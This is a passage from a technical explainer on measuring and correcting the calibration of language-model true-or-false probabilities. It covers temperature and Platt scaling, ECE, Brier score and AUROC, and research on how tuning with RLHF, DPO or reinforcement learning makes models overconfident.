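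The usual way to find T is to minimise the log loss, the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Confident mistakes raise the loss the most. Suppose a model gives 90% to its favoured answer on each of 100 statements but is right on only 70. Its log loss is 0.76. A temperature of about 2.6 turns the 90% into 70% and lowers the loss to 0.61, the lowest that any temperature can achieve here.

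Researchers fit T on one set of questions and use it on another, because a correction looks better than it is on the questions used to fit it. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a study of how models respond to small changes in French text, fitted one temperature per model on 840 items set aside from the test. It chose the value between 0.05 and 200 that gave the lowest log loss and kept it fixed for the test. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used 1,000 questions for the fit and another 1,000 for its main experiments, but minimised the expected calibration error instead of the log loss. The corrections can be large. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found T = 3.3 for the model Gemma 3 12B on two-choice questions, which turns a reading of 99% into 80%.

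Mattei and Loureiro show that the log loss has a single lowest point if the model gets at least one of the fitting statements wrong, so even a simple search will find it. If the model makes no mistakes, the loss keeps falling as the temperature T approaches 0. Fitting T on 20 easy statements, all answered correctly, would therefore push the model's confidence toward 100% in every answer. To prevent this, one can rule out temperatures below 1 or use more statements, including some that the model gets wrong.

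With two answers, neither kind of temperature changes which one the model favours. Temperature divides the logarithm of the odds by T. This logarithm is positive when "True" is more likely and negative when "False" is, and dividing by a positive number doesn't change its sign. If the model gives "True" a higher probability for one statement than for another, it will also still do so after the correction. Temperature scaling can therefore make the percentages better calibrated, but it doesn't improve the model's ability to tell true statements from false ones.

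*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* claims that the ranking also stays the same for its questions with four options, which isn't strictly true. Suppose a model gives 60% and 40% to two of the options on one question, and 55%, 15%, 15% and 15% on another. At T = 1 it is more confident about the first question. At T = 0.5 its top answer has 69% on the first and 82% on the second, so the order reverses.

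Since temperature cannot move a reading across 50%, it cannot remove a bias towards "True". If only 40% of the statements that a model rates at 60% are true, temperature can at best bring the reading close to 50%. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about sampling, where temperature can only flatten or sharpen the model's existing probabilities. The "N/A" correction from the previous section can move a reading across 50%. With "N/A" readings of 70% for "True" and 30% for "False", it would turn a 60% reading into 39%. Mattei and Loureiro prove more generally that, among corrections that only multiply, mix and shift the logits, temperature scaling is the only one that never changes the favoured answer.

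Temperature scaling may also fail when a model puts almost all the probability on one token every time. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) argues that the remaining differences between logits are then mostly noise, and that rescaling them can't recover a useful confidence. It gives this as a reason for not testing other temperatures, not as an experimental result.

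### Results that go against intuition

Raising the temperature always spreads the probability in a single prediction more evenly, and lowering it concentrates the probability. Mattei and Loureiro show that neither rule has to hold for the average over many predictions. Suppose a model gives "True" 90% on half of a set of statements and 40% on the other half, for an average of 65%. At T = 0, the model prints "True" for the first half and "False" for the second, so lowering the temperature has moved the overall share of "True" from 65% to an even 50%.

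Temperature affects the bias test from the previous section, where the average should be about 50%. The model in the example would fail at T = 1, with an average of 65%, but someone who counted printed words at T = 0 would find no bias. The test should use the probabilities at T = 1.

The effect of temperature on longer texts can be even less predictable, because the software applies it to one token at a time, not to the whole text. Mattei and Loureiro build a tiny language model that writes two tokens, each a 0 or a 1. The first is a 1 with a probability of 51%. The second is almost certainly a 0 if the first was a 0, and has a 51% probability of being a 1 if the first was a 1.

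Lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 makes each choice less random, but it also makes the first token a 1 more often (60% of the time instead of 52%), and the second token is much harder to predict after a 1. The increase in 1s slightly outweighs the reduced randomness of each choice, so the entropy of the whole text, a measure of how unpredictable it is, rises from 1.053 to 1.077 before falling to zero at still lower temperatures. The increase in entropy is small, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open how much it matters in real language models.

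The two-answer formula can correct for temperature when the model gives a one-word verdict, but not when it writes out its reasoning first. Suppose a model begins its reasoning in one of three ways, with probabilities of 30%, 25% and 45%, where the first two always lead to "True" and the third to "False". At T = 1, 55% of replies end with "True". At a low temperature, the model nearly always begins in the third way and ends with "False". The formula can't recover the 55% from those replies because the temperature acted on the reasoning and not on the verdict, so the replies have to be sampled at T = 1.

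## Checking whether the probabilities are calibrated

Checking a model's calibration requires a few hundred statements with known answers and a way to measure the gap between the model's probabilities and those answers.

### Running the test

The statements should be the same kind the model will later judge, because good calibration on school geography doesn't guarantee good calibration on medicine. Each answer should be easy to look up and should not have changed since the developer collected the training text. The prompt, the list of answer tokens and the temperature (T = 1) should stay the same throughout.

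The next step is to sort the statements by their readings, split them, usually into ten groups, and compare each group's average reading with the share of its statements that are true. If the readings in a group average 72% but only 58% of its statements are true, those readings are too high by an average of 14 points.

Kadavath and colleagues put the same number of predictions into each of ten groups, while Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, divided the scale into intervals of equal width, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. Equal widths are easier to interpret. But if nearly all of a model's readings are close to 0% or 100%, the middle intervals will be almost empty, and the share of true statements in a group of, say, six is too unreliable to show whether the model is calibrated there.

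Chance also produces gaps. The standard error formula for repeated sampling works here too, with *n* as the number of statements in the group. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 70% to each of 50 statements, the standard error is 0.065, so the share that is true will usually fall between 57% and 83%. A ten-point gap in a group that size is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration.

### Measuring the gap

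A reliability diagram plots each group as a point, with its average reading on the horizontal axis and its share of true statements on the vertical axis. If the model is perfectly calibrated, all the points lie on the diagonal. If its readings are too extreme, the points on the left lie above the diagonal and those on the right lie below it. The diagram doesn't show how many statements each point represents, so researchers often add a histogram underneath.

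The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average distance between the points and the diagonal, with larger groups counting for more. If group *m* contains $n_m$ of the *N* statements, with an average reading of $r_m$ and a share $f_m$ that is true,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,|f_m - r_m|$$

Readings can have an ECE of 0 and still be useless. If half the statements in a set are true and a model gives 50% to every one, its ECE is 0, but its readings don't help distinguish the true statements from the false ones. Errors can also cancel out within a group. A model might give 70% to equal numbers of statements about geography and medicine. If 90% of the geography statements and 50% of the medicine statements are true, the group looks perfectly calibrated.

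The Brier score is the average squared difference between the reading and the outcome, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - c_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the reading for statement *i* and $c_i$ is its outcome. Lower scores are better, and giving every statement 50% scores 0.25. If a group of statements all have the same reading *r* and a share *f* of them are true, the group's score is $f(1-f) + (r-f)^2$. The second term is the squared calibration gap. The first depends on the mix of true and false statements in the group, and is zero only if they are all true or all false.

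The Brier score therefore rewards a model for separating true statements from false ones, which the ECE does not. But the total doesn't show which of the two terms made it good or bad. The score also depends on the questions. Kadavath and colleagues found that small models wrote computer programs that were almost always wrong, so these models could get a good Brier score by rating everything they wrote as false.

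The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well the readings separate true statements from false ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement has a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A model that gave 51% to every true statement and 49% to every false one would have an AUROC of 1, although its percentages would be far too close to 50%.

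### Five groups at three temperatures

Suppose a model's readings divide statements into five groups of equal size, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the fraction of true statements in each group exactly equals its reading. The table shows the effect of sharpening these readings with a lower temperature, and includes the log loss from the previous section.

| | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
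| Reading for the group that is 10% true | 0.100 | 0.012 | 0.00002 |
| Reading for the group that is 30% true | 0.300 | 0.155 | 0.014 |
| Reading for the group that is 50% true | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Reading for the group that is 70% true | 0.700 | 0.845 | 0.986 |
| Reading for the group that is 90% true | 0.900 | 0.988 | 0.99998 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.093 | 0.154 |
| Brier score | 0.170 | 0.181 | 0.207 |
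| Log loss | 0.513 | 0.590 | 1.092 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

At T = 1 every gap is zero, so the ECE is zero. The Brier score is the average of 0.09, 0.21, 0.25, 0.21 and 0.09, which is 0.170. It is above zero because each group contains both true and false statements. At T = 0.5 the gaps are 0.088, 0.145, 0, 0.145 and 0.088, so the ECE is their average, 0.093.

The temperature affects neither the favoured answers nor the ranking of the statements by probability. At all three temperatures, accuracy is 74%, counting the evenly split group as half right, and the AUROC is 0.82. These two measures therefore do not show that the readings at T = 0.2 are badly overconfident.

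The scores can also rank models differently. The model at T = 0.2 has a better Brier score (0.207) than one that gives 50% to everything (0.25). Its log loss is worse (1.092 against 0.693) because one in ten of the statements with a reading of 99.998% is false, and each of these adds about 11 to the total. Its ECE is also worse. The model might still suit someone who only needs to sort statements into likely and unlikely, but it doesn't suit someone who acts on the percentages.

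Even a perfectly calibrated model rarely has an ECE of zero on real data. The ECE adds up the sizes of the gaps regardless of direction, so chance errors in different groups don't cancel out. With 100 statements in each of the five groups, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.03 on average. With 20 per group, the average would be about 0.07, which is hard to distinguish from the 0.093 at T = 0.5.

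Many researchers calculate the ECE for whichever answer the model favours, which can hide a bias towards "True". Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 80% for half the statements in a set, of which 70% are true, and 20% for the other half, of which 10% are true. The probability is ten points too high in both halves, so the ECE for "True" is 0.10. But the favoured answer always has a probability of 80%, and it is right 70% of the time in the first half and 90% in the second. That averages 80%, so the ECE for the favoured answer is 0. The probability of "True" is therefore safer to use for true-or-false readings.

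### Calibration in Anthropic's base models

Kadavath and colleagues tested base models of four sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters. They took their questions mainly from BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks from many researchers. For the true-or-false test, they used their lettered prompt and the half-true set described earlier.

The largest model was well calibrated over most of the range, but overconfident near 0% and 100%. People are most likely to act on those readings without checking, so they are worth testing separately. Ten groups may be too few for this, because a group that runs from 90% to 100% combines readings of 92% and 99%, hiding any difference in their reliability.

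Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. Larger models also answered more questions correctly, but when the researchers compared the tasks in BIG Bench with each other, they found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration. A model could be well calibrated on a task it did badly on if it gave its answers low probabilities.

Calibration was usually good without worked examples in the prompt, and five examples improved it further. The researchers took these examples from the same test as the question, and for BIG Bench, from the same task. Examples that only loosely resemble the new statements may improve calibration less.

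When the models judged their own answers, adding more examples mainly improved calibration and improved the AUROC much less. The examples helped the models choose suitable percentages more than they helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The "none of the above" option, which lowered accuracy, also harmed calibration. The model's probabilities for the last option in a list were fairly reliable when that option was an ordinary answer, but much less reliable when it was "none of the above." Calibration was also worse in BIG Bench's usual format, where the model has to write out the whole answer instead of a letter. A model that is well calibrated in one format may therefore be poorly calibrated in another, so its calibration has to be tested in each new format.

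Another experiment in the paper shows why it helps to report more than one score. The researchers gave the largest model an additional output and trained it on trivia questions to estimate the probability that the model would answer correctly. On arithmetic questions, which were not part of this training, the estimates ranked the questions well (AUROC 0.928), but many of the probabilities were wrong (Brier score 0.194). After the researchers added arithmetic and two other tasks to the training, the AUROC rose to 0.987 and the Brier score fell to 0.042.

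The output trained on trivia did worse on a story-completion task. Its Brier score was 0.431, well above the 0.25 it would have received for answering 50% every time, because it gave low probabilities to nearly all the questions, including many that the model could answer. These figures are for a specially trained output, not the probability of the token "True", but the same failure could occur with any measure of confidence.

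### The limits of a half-true set

A test set in which half the statements are true reveals a general bias towards "True" or "False". It also prevents a model from scoring well by always giving the more common answer.

However, the readings may be calibrated only for a set with that mixture of true and false statements. Suppose a reading of 70% is exactly right in a set where half the statements are true, so 70 statements with this reading are true for every 30 that are false. If someone then uses the model on claims of which only one in ten is true, true statements become one-fifth as common and false ones 1.8 times as common. There would be 14 true statements for every 54 false ones, and only 21% of the statements with a reading of 70% would be true.

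This calculation assumes that the model gives the same readings to true and false statements as before. Worked examples with the new mixture might shift the readings in the right direction, but one would have to test that. If the share of true statements in real use is known, it is safest to build a test set with the same share.

A test set built from multiple-choice exam questions doesn't show whether the readings are reliable for false claims in ordinary text. The wrong options in those questions are usually single names or phrases written for the question, while false claims in ordinary text can be half true, out of date or widely believed.

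Kadavath and colleagues tested their models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, and found that the large models could be well calibrated when the prompt listed the answers. This is encouraging, but choosing between listed answers is easier than judging one claim on its own.

### Why predicting text should produce calibration

Base models learn by log loss, applied to each token in the training text. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the lowest average loss by stating the true probability. If a share *f* of some group of statements is true and the model gives each of them a probability *q* of being true, the average loss is

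$$-f\ln q - (1-f)\ln(1-q)$$

The average log loss is lowest when *q*, the probability the model gives to an answer, equals *f*, the fraction of such answers that are right. Suppose a model gives 70% to answers that are right 60% of the time. Its average loss is 0.696, and lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce it to 0.673. A systematic gap like this means that training has left the loss higher than it could be. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, but accuracy is not. A model trained only to get the favoured answer right would gain nothing by changing a confidence of 99% to 60%.

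However, the loss measures how well a model predicts text, and text can be wrong. If 80% of the people who write about a certain myth call it true, a model that predicts their verdicts well should give "true" a probability of about 80%, even though the myth is false. So the argument gives reason to expect calibration about facts only where writers' verdicts are mostly right, and it doesn't apply to questions unlike anything in the training text.

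The argument is fairly direct for a true-or-false question, because the model computes its confidence as the probability of one token. It is less clear why the argument should work for open questions, because a model asked for the capital of France never computes the total probability of all the answers that mean Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues proposed an explanation in November 2025, using a property they call local loss optimality.

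The researchers consider a family of simple adjustments to a model, such as "whenever the most likely answer has a total probability of 70%, reduce it to 60%". A model is locally loss-optimal if none of these adjustments would lower its loss. They prove that this is true exactly when the model is perfectly calibrated on its most likely answer.

Applying this proof to real models relies on the assumption that training has already made nearly every adjustment that a model could easily learn. Earlier mathematical work partly supports this assumption, but nobody has proved it for language models. It is weaker than assuming that training has found the best possible model, because harder improvements may still be possible.

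It remains to be shown that the adjustments are easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" a less likely answer, it has to change the probabilities of the first token, before it has settled on a wording. To do this, it needs to estimate how likely its final answer is to mean Paris. The researchers prove that a small addition to the model can make the adjustment if the model has such estimates at every stage of the answer. This shows that a model can represent the adjustment, but not that it will learn to do so in training.

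They predict that a base model will be calibrated if it can predict the likely distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it can't identify the correct one. When the answer is a single token, "True" or "False", the next-token probabilities already give that distribution, so calibration should be easiest in this case.

### Base models from other companies

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the prediction in more than 650 experiments on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions covered trivia, difficult facts, school mathematics and competition mathematics. Each prompt contained five worked examples, and the models answered in a word or phrase, in a sentence, or after writing out their reasoning. The researchers measured confidence using the repeated sampling described earlier.

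When base models answered in a phrase or a sentence, they were well calibrated in nearly all the experiments. The wording of the answers made little difference, as the theory predicts. Model size also made little difference, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues found that size did matter for multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. One possible reason is that judging lettered options is a separate skill that small models learn poorly, but neither paper tests this.

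The researchers also checked whether the models could predict their own answers. They trained small additions to five Qwen base models to give the final answer to a school mathematics problem immediately, in the same proportions as the model's own sampled answers. Where the addition succeeded, the original model was usually well calibrated. The poor results came from the experiments with written reasoning and from the smallest model when it answered in sentences. This supports the theory, but the evidence is a correlation across 15 cases from one family of models.

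Base models were calibrated on mathematics when they had to answer immediately but not when they reasoned first, so the subject itself did not cause the miscalibration. According to the theory, a model can't estimate in advance how often its reasoning will reach each answer. Reasoning is useful because it reaches answers that the model could not have given immediately, and this is also why the model can't predict them.

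Where the confidence scores were off, they were too low. Suppose 60% of the samples on every question end with the correct answer and the rest are spread over various wrong ones. The most common answer is then almost always right, but its confidence is only 60%.

These results extend the evidence well beyond Anthropic's models, but they measure how often the models gave each sampled answer rather than the probability of "True". They also concern only the favoured answer, so they could miss a bias towards "True" like the one in the 80% and 20% example. The researchers say their theory extends to a stricter kind of calibration that checks each answer separately, but they did not test this. They also would not expect it to hold on TruthfulQA, where widespread misconceptions make the questions unlike the text that the theory assumes. This doesn't contradict the good results of Kadavath and colleagues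 on the same questions, because the theory doesn't determine what happens there.

### Evidence that base models are miscalibrated

Jiang and colleagues asked in 2020 whether language models' probabilities were well calibrated on question answering, and answered with "a relatively emphatic no". Most of their experiments used UnifiedQA, a version of Google's model T5 that other researchers had trained further to answer questions. They also tested T5 itself and two other models without this additional training. The table shows their results on one collection of multiple-choice questions.

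| Model | Parameters | Correct answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 3 billion | 31.3% | 0.231 |
| T5 | 11 billion | 35.9% | 0.206 |
| BART | 0.4 billion | 29.5% | 0.225 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.7 billion | 27.2% | 0.244 |

These models answered few questions correctly, but a model with little knowledge can still be well calibrated. If it can't tell four options apart, it could give each a probability of 25%, which is how often a guess would be right. T5 instead gave most of the options a probability close to 0 or 1.

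The choice of measure doesn't explain the high ECEs. Jiang and colleagues counted every option, including those the model rejected, whereas Kadavath and colleagues counted only the favoured one and noted that this makes the ECE larger. For example, if a model put all its probability on one of four options and was right 27% of the time, its ECE would be 0.73 for the favoured answers but only 0.365 for all the options. Counting only the favoured answers would therefore probably have made the figures in the table even higher.

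The format is a more likely explanation. The models saw lettered options, but Jiang and colleagues scored the full text of each answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so the result depends on the wording. In one of their examples, the correct answer "devoted" had a probability of 0.04, while "dedicated", which means much the same, had 0.94. Multiplying can also turn modest differences between token probabilities into a very large difference between answers. Kadavath and colleagues compared the two formats on the same models and found that calibration was poorer when a model had to write out the answer.

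T5 was also trained differently, by filling gaps in text instead of continuing it, so a list of options after a question may have been unfamiliar input. Size alone is an unlikely cause, since the 11-billion-parameter T5 was much larger than many of the models that Nakkiran and colleagues found to be well calibrated. No experiment varied the model type and the format separately, so we can't say how much each contributed. Still, the 2020 results are a good reason not to expect every untuned model to be calibrated in every format.

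Studies also disagree about how worked examples in the prompt affect calibration. In *A Study on the Calibration of In-Context Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) varied the number of examples across a broad range of language and reasoning tasks. Calibration tended to get worse with the first few examples and then improve as more were added. Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, found that calibration was better with five examples than with none.

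Both findings can be right. A model may learn from a few examples which answers are common before it has enough evidence to set its confidence, as when all the "How" questions in the nonsense test happened to be absurd. Whether or not this explains the difference, a calibration test with no examples doesn't show how the model will behave with three, so the test should use the same number of examples as the final prompt.

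*Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners* (2023) compared prompts without examples, prompts with examples and further training, and found a relatively high expected calibration error (ECE) for all three on most tasks. The results varied with the task and with whether the model might have seen the data during its original training. Calibration on published test questions may therefore be a poor guide to calibration on new statements. Writing at least some of the test statements from scratch and comparing the model's calibration on them with its calibration on the published ones can show whether the two differ.

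It is still unclear whether adding examples to the prompt improves calibration in recent models. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) found that accuracy generally rose with more examples, while calibration error changed erratically and sometimes increased. On one task, deciding when to use a software tool, calibration worsened even though accuracy was stable. The experiments used tuned models, so they don't show whether a 2026 base model would behave the same way.

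## Overconfidence after further training, and how to correct it

The well-calibrated models in the previous section were mostly base models. Most people use tuned models, whose probabilities tend to be too close to 0 and 1. Answers with a reading of 99% may be right only 85% of the time. If tuning has stretched all the readings by a similar amount, a single correction factor can remove most of the overconfidence. But if it has pushed right and wrong answers alike to 99.99%, there may be no way to recover useful confidence estimates from the readings.

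### Why rewards push probabilities to the extremes

Take a group of statements, 70% of them true, that a base model cannot tell apart. Log loss gives the model a reason to keep 30% on "False". In reinforcement learning, the model instead prints an answer and receives a reward, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it prints "True" with probability *q*, its average reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

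The expected reward rises with *q*, from 0.58 at *q* = 0.7 to 0.70 at *q* = 1, so training pushes the model towards printing "True" every time. The 30% probability on "False" was useful information, but keeping it now lowers the reward.

Developers usually hold the model back with a penalty for moving away from its original probabilities. The standard penalty, the KL divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new probabilities and the old ones, and a weight β sets its strength. With two answers, the best trade-off between reward and penalty has a simple form. The log-odds of "True" (the natural logarithm of its odds) rise by the difference in average reward between "True" and "False", divided by β. If the base model is well calibrated and gives "True" a probability *p*, that difference is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, so

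$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{2p-1}{\beta}$$

The table shows the result for β = 1/3 and the effect of then applying a temperature of 2.5 to the tuned model's readings.

| Base model's reading | Tuned model's reading | Tuned reading at T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 73% | 60% |
| 70% | 89% | 69% |
| 90% | 99% | 86% |

Tuning has made the model overconfident but has kept the readings in the same order. It has multiplied the log-odds by between 2.1 and 2.5. Lowering the temperature would have close to the same effect, so raising it nearly reverses the change. A weaker penalty makes the effect much larger, and at β = 0.05 the 70% reading would become 99.99%.

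In RLHF, the reward reflects what people like, which may be a popular misconception or a firm tone. Tuning can then change which answer the model gives the higher probability, and adjusting the temperature cannot reverse that.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains without a reward model, using pairs of replies to raise the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. A weight, β, limits how far the model moves. If raters preferred "True" in 70% of otherwise similar pairs, the DPO loss is lowest when the log-odds of "True" have risen by 0.85/β. At β = 0.1, a model that initially gave "True" a probability of 70% would end at 99.99%, even though raters preferred "False" in 30% of the pairs.

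Reasoning models are often trained with rewards from a program that checks their answers. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out that on open questions, every wrong answer earns zero reward, whether the model repeats it or varies it. The model can therefore settle on one wrong answer, and repeated sampling will then show the same confidence as on a question it gets right.

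### Calibration before and after tuning

The best-known evidence is a pair of graphs in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They plot the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the letters A, B, C and D against how often those answers were correct, using part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Before further training, the probabilities generally matched the frequencies. OpenAI reports that calibration was significantly worse afterwards. Yet on TruthfulQA, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before further training and much better after it. Further training can therefore improve a model's answers while making its probabilities less reliable.

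The size of the error varies a great deal between models, even those from the same company. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 96%, it was correct 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were correct only 55% of the time. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

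Nakkiran and colleagues came closer to isolating the cause by comparing three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version with supervised training on instructions and replies, and that supervised version after further training with DPO. Using repeated sampling to measure confidence, they found the DPO version significantly miscalibrated and the other two better calibrated. Since the DPO version started from the supervised one, the extra miscalibration must have come from the DPO stage, at least in this one family. This fits their theory, because supervised training still uses log loss, a proper scoring rule, and DPO does not.

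The wider results are less uniform. Many tuned models were overconfident, but when these models wrote out their reasoning, they were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on competition mathematics. Raising the temperature for every tuned model will therefore sometimes make the readings worse.

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* repeated OpenAI's test on open models released in 2024 and 2025. The prompt gave three worked examples and asked for a single letter, and the researchers read the probabilities of the four letters. In most families, the tuned versions had a higher ECE than the base versions. Many tuned versions put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question. Mistral's models were an exception. Calibration errors were larger on arithmetic and graduate-level science than on questions that mainly require recall.

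The same study found that calibration varies among reasoning models. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on an option early in their reasoning, and their letter probabilities collapsed as they did in the other tuned models. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options before answering, and their calibration was about as good as that of the base models or better, though they generated much more text. These differences line up with which company made the model, not with its size or design, which suggests that training methods are responsible. The companies have not published enough about those methods to confirm this.

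A controlled comparison avoids that problem by training one model in several ways. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, started from a tuned model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and used the same mixture of mathematics problems for three further kinds of training:

- supervised training on a larger model's solutions, keeping only those that reached the right answer
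- reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers
- on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the larger model's token probabilities along the way

One study measured a model's confidence before it began to reason, by how concentrated its next-token probabilities were on a few tokens, and tested whether this predicted success. The AUROC was 0.59 for the starting model, 0.53 after supervised training, 0.64 after distillation and 0.32 after reinforcement learning. A value below 0.5 means the model tended to be more confident about the problems it went on to fail. On the largest of the four test sets, the AUROC after reinforcement learning was 0.26.

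The model trained by reinforcement learning had the most useful confidence of the three when confidence was measured after the reasoning was complete. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. Counting only the 10% of solutions with the highest confidence raised the reinforcement-learning model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4% after supervised training and from 58.5% to 53.5% after distillation. These figures concern mathematics and a different measure from the probability of "True", but they show that it is too simple to say reinforcement learning "ruins" confidence, since in this case the result depended on when confidence was measured.

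The effect of a right-or-wrong reward can also be small. Yu and colleagues trained models from three families with such a reward and measured confidence by agreement among sampled answers. Averaged over four sets of questions, the ECE rose from 0.173 to 0.186 for Llama and from 0.201 to 0.206 for Mistral, and stayed at about 0.26 for Qwen. At least the Llama model had already been instruction-tuned, so most of the loss of calibration may have happened before this training began.

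### Is reinforcement learning the cause?

In early 2023, many people who followed OpenAI's models blamed RLHF for "mode collapse", a sharp narrowing of the range of outputs. The idea had spread through the post *Mysteries of mode collapse*, but the model it described, text-davinci-002, turned out not to have been trained with RLHF. A researcher at the AI company Conjecture then compared that model with text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, in the forum post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*.

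One test asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. The supervised model, text-davinci-002, put most of its probability on 97, but the RLHF model did not. Across four prompts, two from the original post and two new ones, the base model did not clearly tend to have the most evenly spread probabilities. The post suggests that the penalty in RLHF keeps a model close to its base version, whereas ordinary supervised training usually has no such penalty.

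One critic replied that anyone who asked the RLHF model for poems could easily see that it was narrower. It kept producing cheerful rhyming verse, even when told not to rhyme, while text-davinci-002 changed style easily. The critic argued that the test had measured the wrong thing, because a model can have many likely next words at each step and still end every story at a wedding. The author answered that mode collapse was real but hard to measure, and doubted that RLHF needs special measures to prevent it, since Anthropic had said the penalty might not matter. The critic noted that OpenAI had also mixed original training text into its RLHF, which would have a similar effect to the penalty.

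A true-or-false reading uses the probabilities of a single token, so the objection about poems has less force. But a request for a random number has no right answer, so always saying 97 doesn't show that a model is overconfident about facts. The author later added a note that the *GPT-4 Technical Report* had found poorer calibration after RLHF, which is more relevant evidence than the random numbers or the poems.

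The forum result seems to conflict with that of Nakkiran and colleagues, whose supervised model stayed better calibrated than the DPO one. The choice of training examples may explain the difference. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 partly on replies that raters had given top marks. Log loss teaches a model to match the frequencies in its training examples. If 70% of a model's replies say "True" and raters discard the rest, all the remaining examples say "True", and a model that matches them perfectly will give "True" a probability of 100%. Supervised training on selected replies can therefore have much the same effect as training on a reward. Nobody has tested this explanation on text-davinci-002, but it means that supervised training does not guarantee calibrated readings.

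### Refitting the temperature

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, described earlier. It requires the model's probabilities for both "true" and "false", and a few hundred statements like the ones the model will judge, with known answers.

One way to fit the temperature is to try values from, say, 0.5 to 20 on half of these statements and keep the one with the lowest log loss. The other half then shows whether the ECE has improved. The AUROC is also worth calculating, because it shows whether the readings separate true statements from false ones at all.

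In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tried temperature scaling on a model that Anthropic had tuned by RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The model's probabilities at first looked very badly calibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on three tests. The researchers describe this as a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that temperature scaling cannot correct.

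A reading of 99% corresponds to odds of 99 to 1, or log-odds of 4.60. Dividing the log-odds by 2.5 gives 1.84, which corresponds to odds of 6.3 to 1, or a probability of about 86%. The estimated chance that the model is wrong rises from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 7. Someone who accepts any answer above 95% without checking would accept this one before the correction but not after it.

Later work supports temperature scaling for other kinds of tuning. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) compared corrections on four open models. For tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, calibration was worst straight after DPO. Temperature scaling improved it, and further training designed to restore calibration gave the lowest ECE. This training requires access to the model's weights, whereas refitting a temperature requires only its probabilities.

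A fitted temperature is specific to the model, the prompt and where the claim appears. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. The test statements and the later ones should therefore appear in the same part of the conversation.

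If a model also leans towards "True", temperature is not enough, because it cannot move a reading across 50%. Platt scaling adds a second number. It multiplies the log-odds by *a* and then adds *b*, again choosing both to minimise the log loss on known answers:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

With *a* = 0.4 and *b* = −0.5, a reading of 90% becomes 59% and one of 60% becomes 42%. Setting *b* to zero gives temperature scaling with T = 1/*a*. Including *b* makes the correction more flexible but more likely to fit chance patterns in a small test set.

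### When no temperature helps

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* distinguishes overconfidence from what it calls polarisation. An overconfident model's readings are too high, but they are still higher for answers more likely to be right. A polarised model's readings are bunched so tightly that they no longer vary with correctness. Changing the temperature only stretches or shrinks existing differences between readings, so it can't make a polarised model's readings vary with correctness again.

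If a model gives 99.99% to its favoured answer on each of 100 questions and gets 70 right, a temperature of 10.9 turns every reading into 70%. The ECE is then zero, but the AUROC is 0.5 because the model gives the same 70% to its right and wrong answers. The corrected readings give only the model's overall accuracy, which was already known from the test set.

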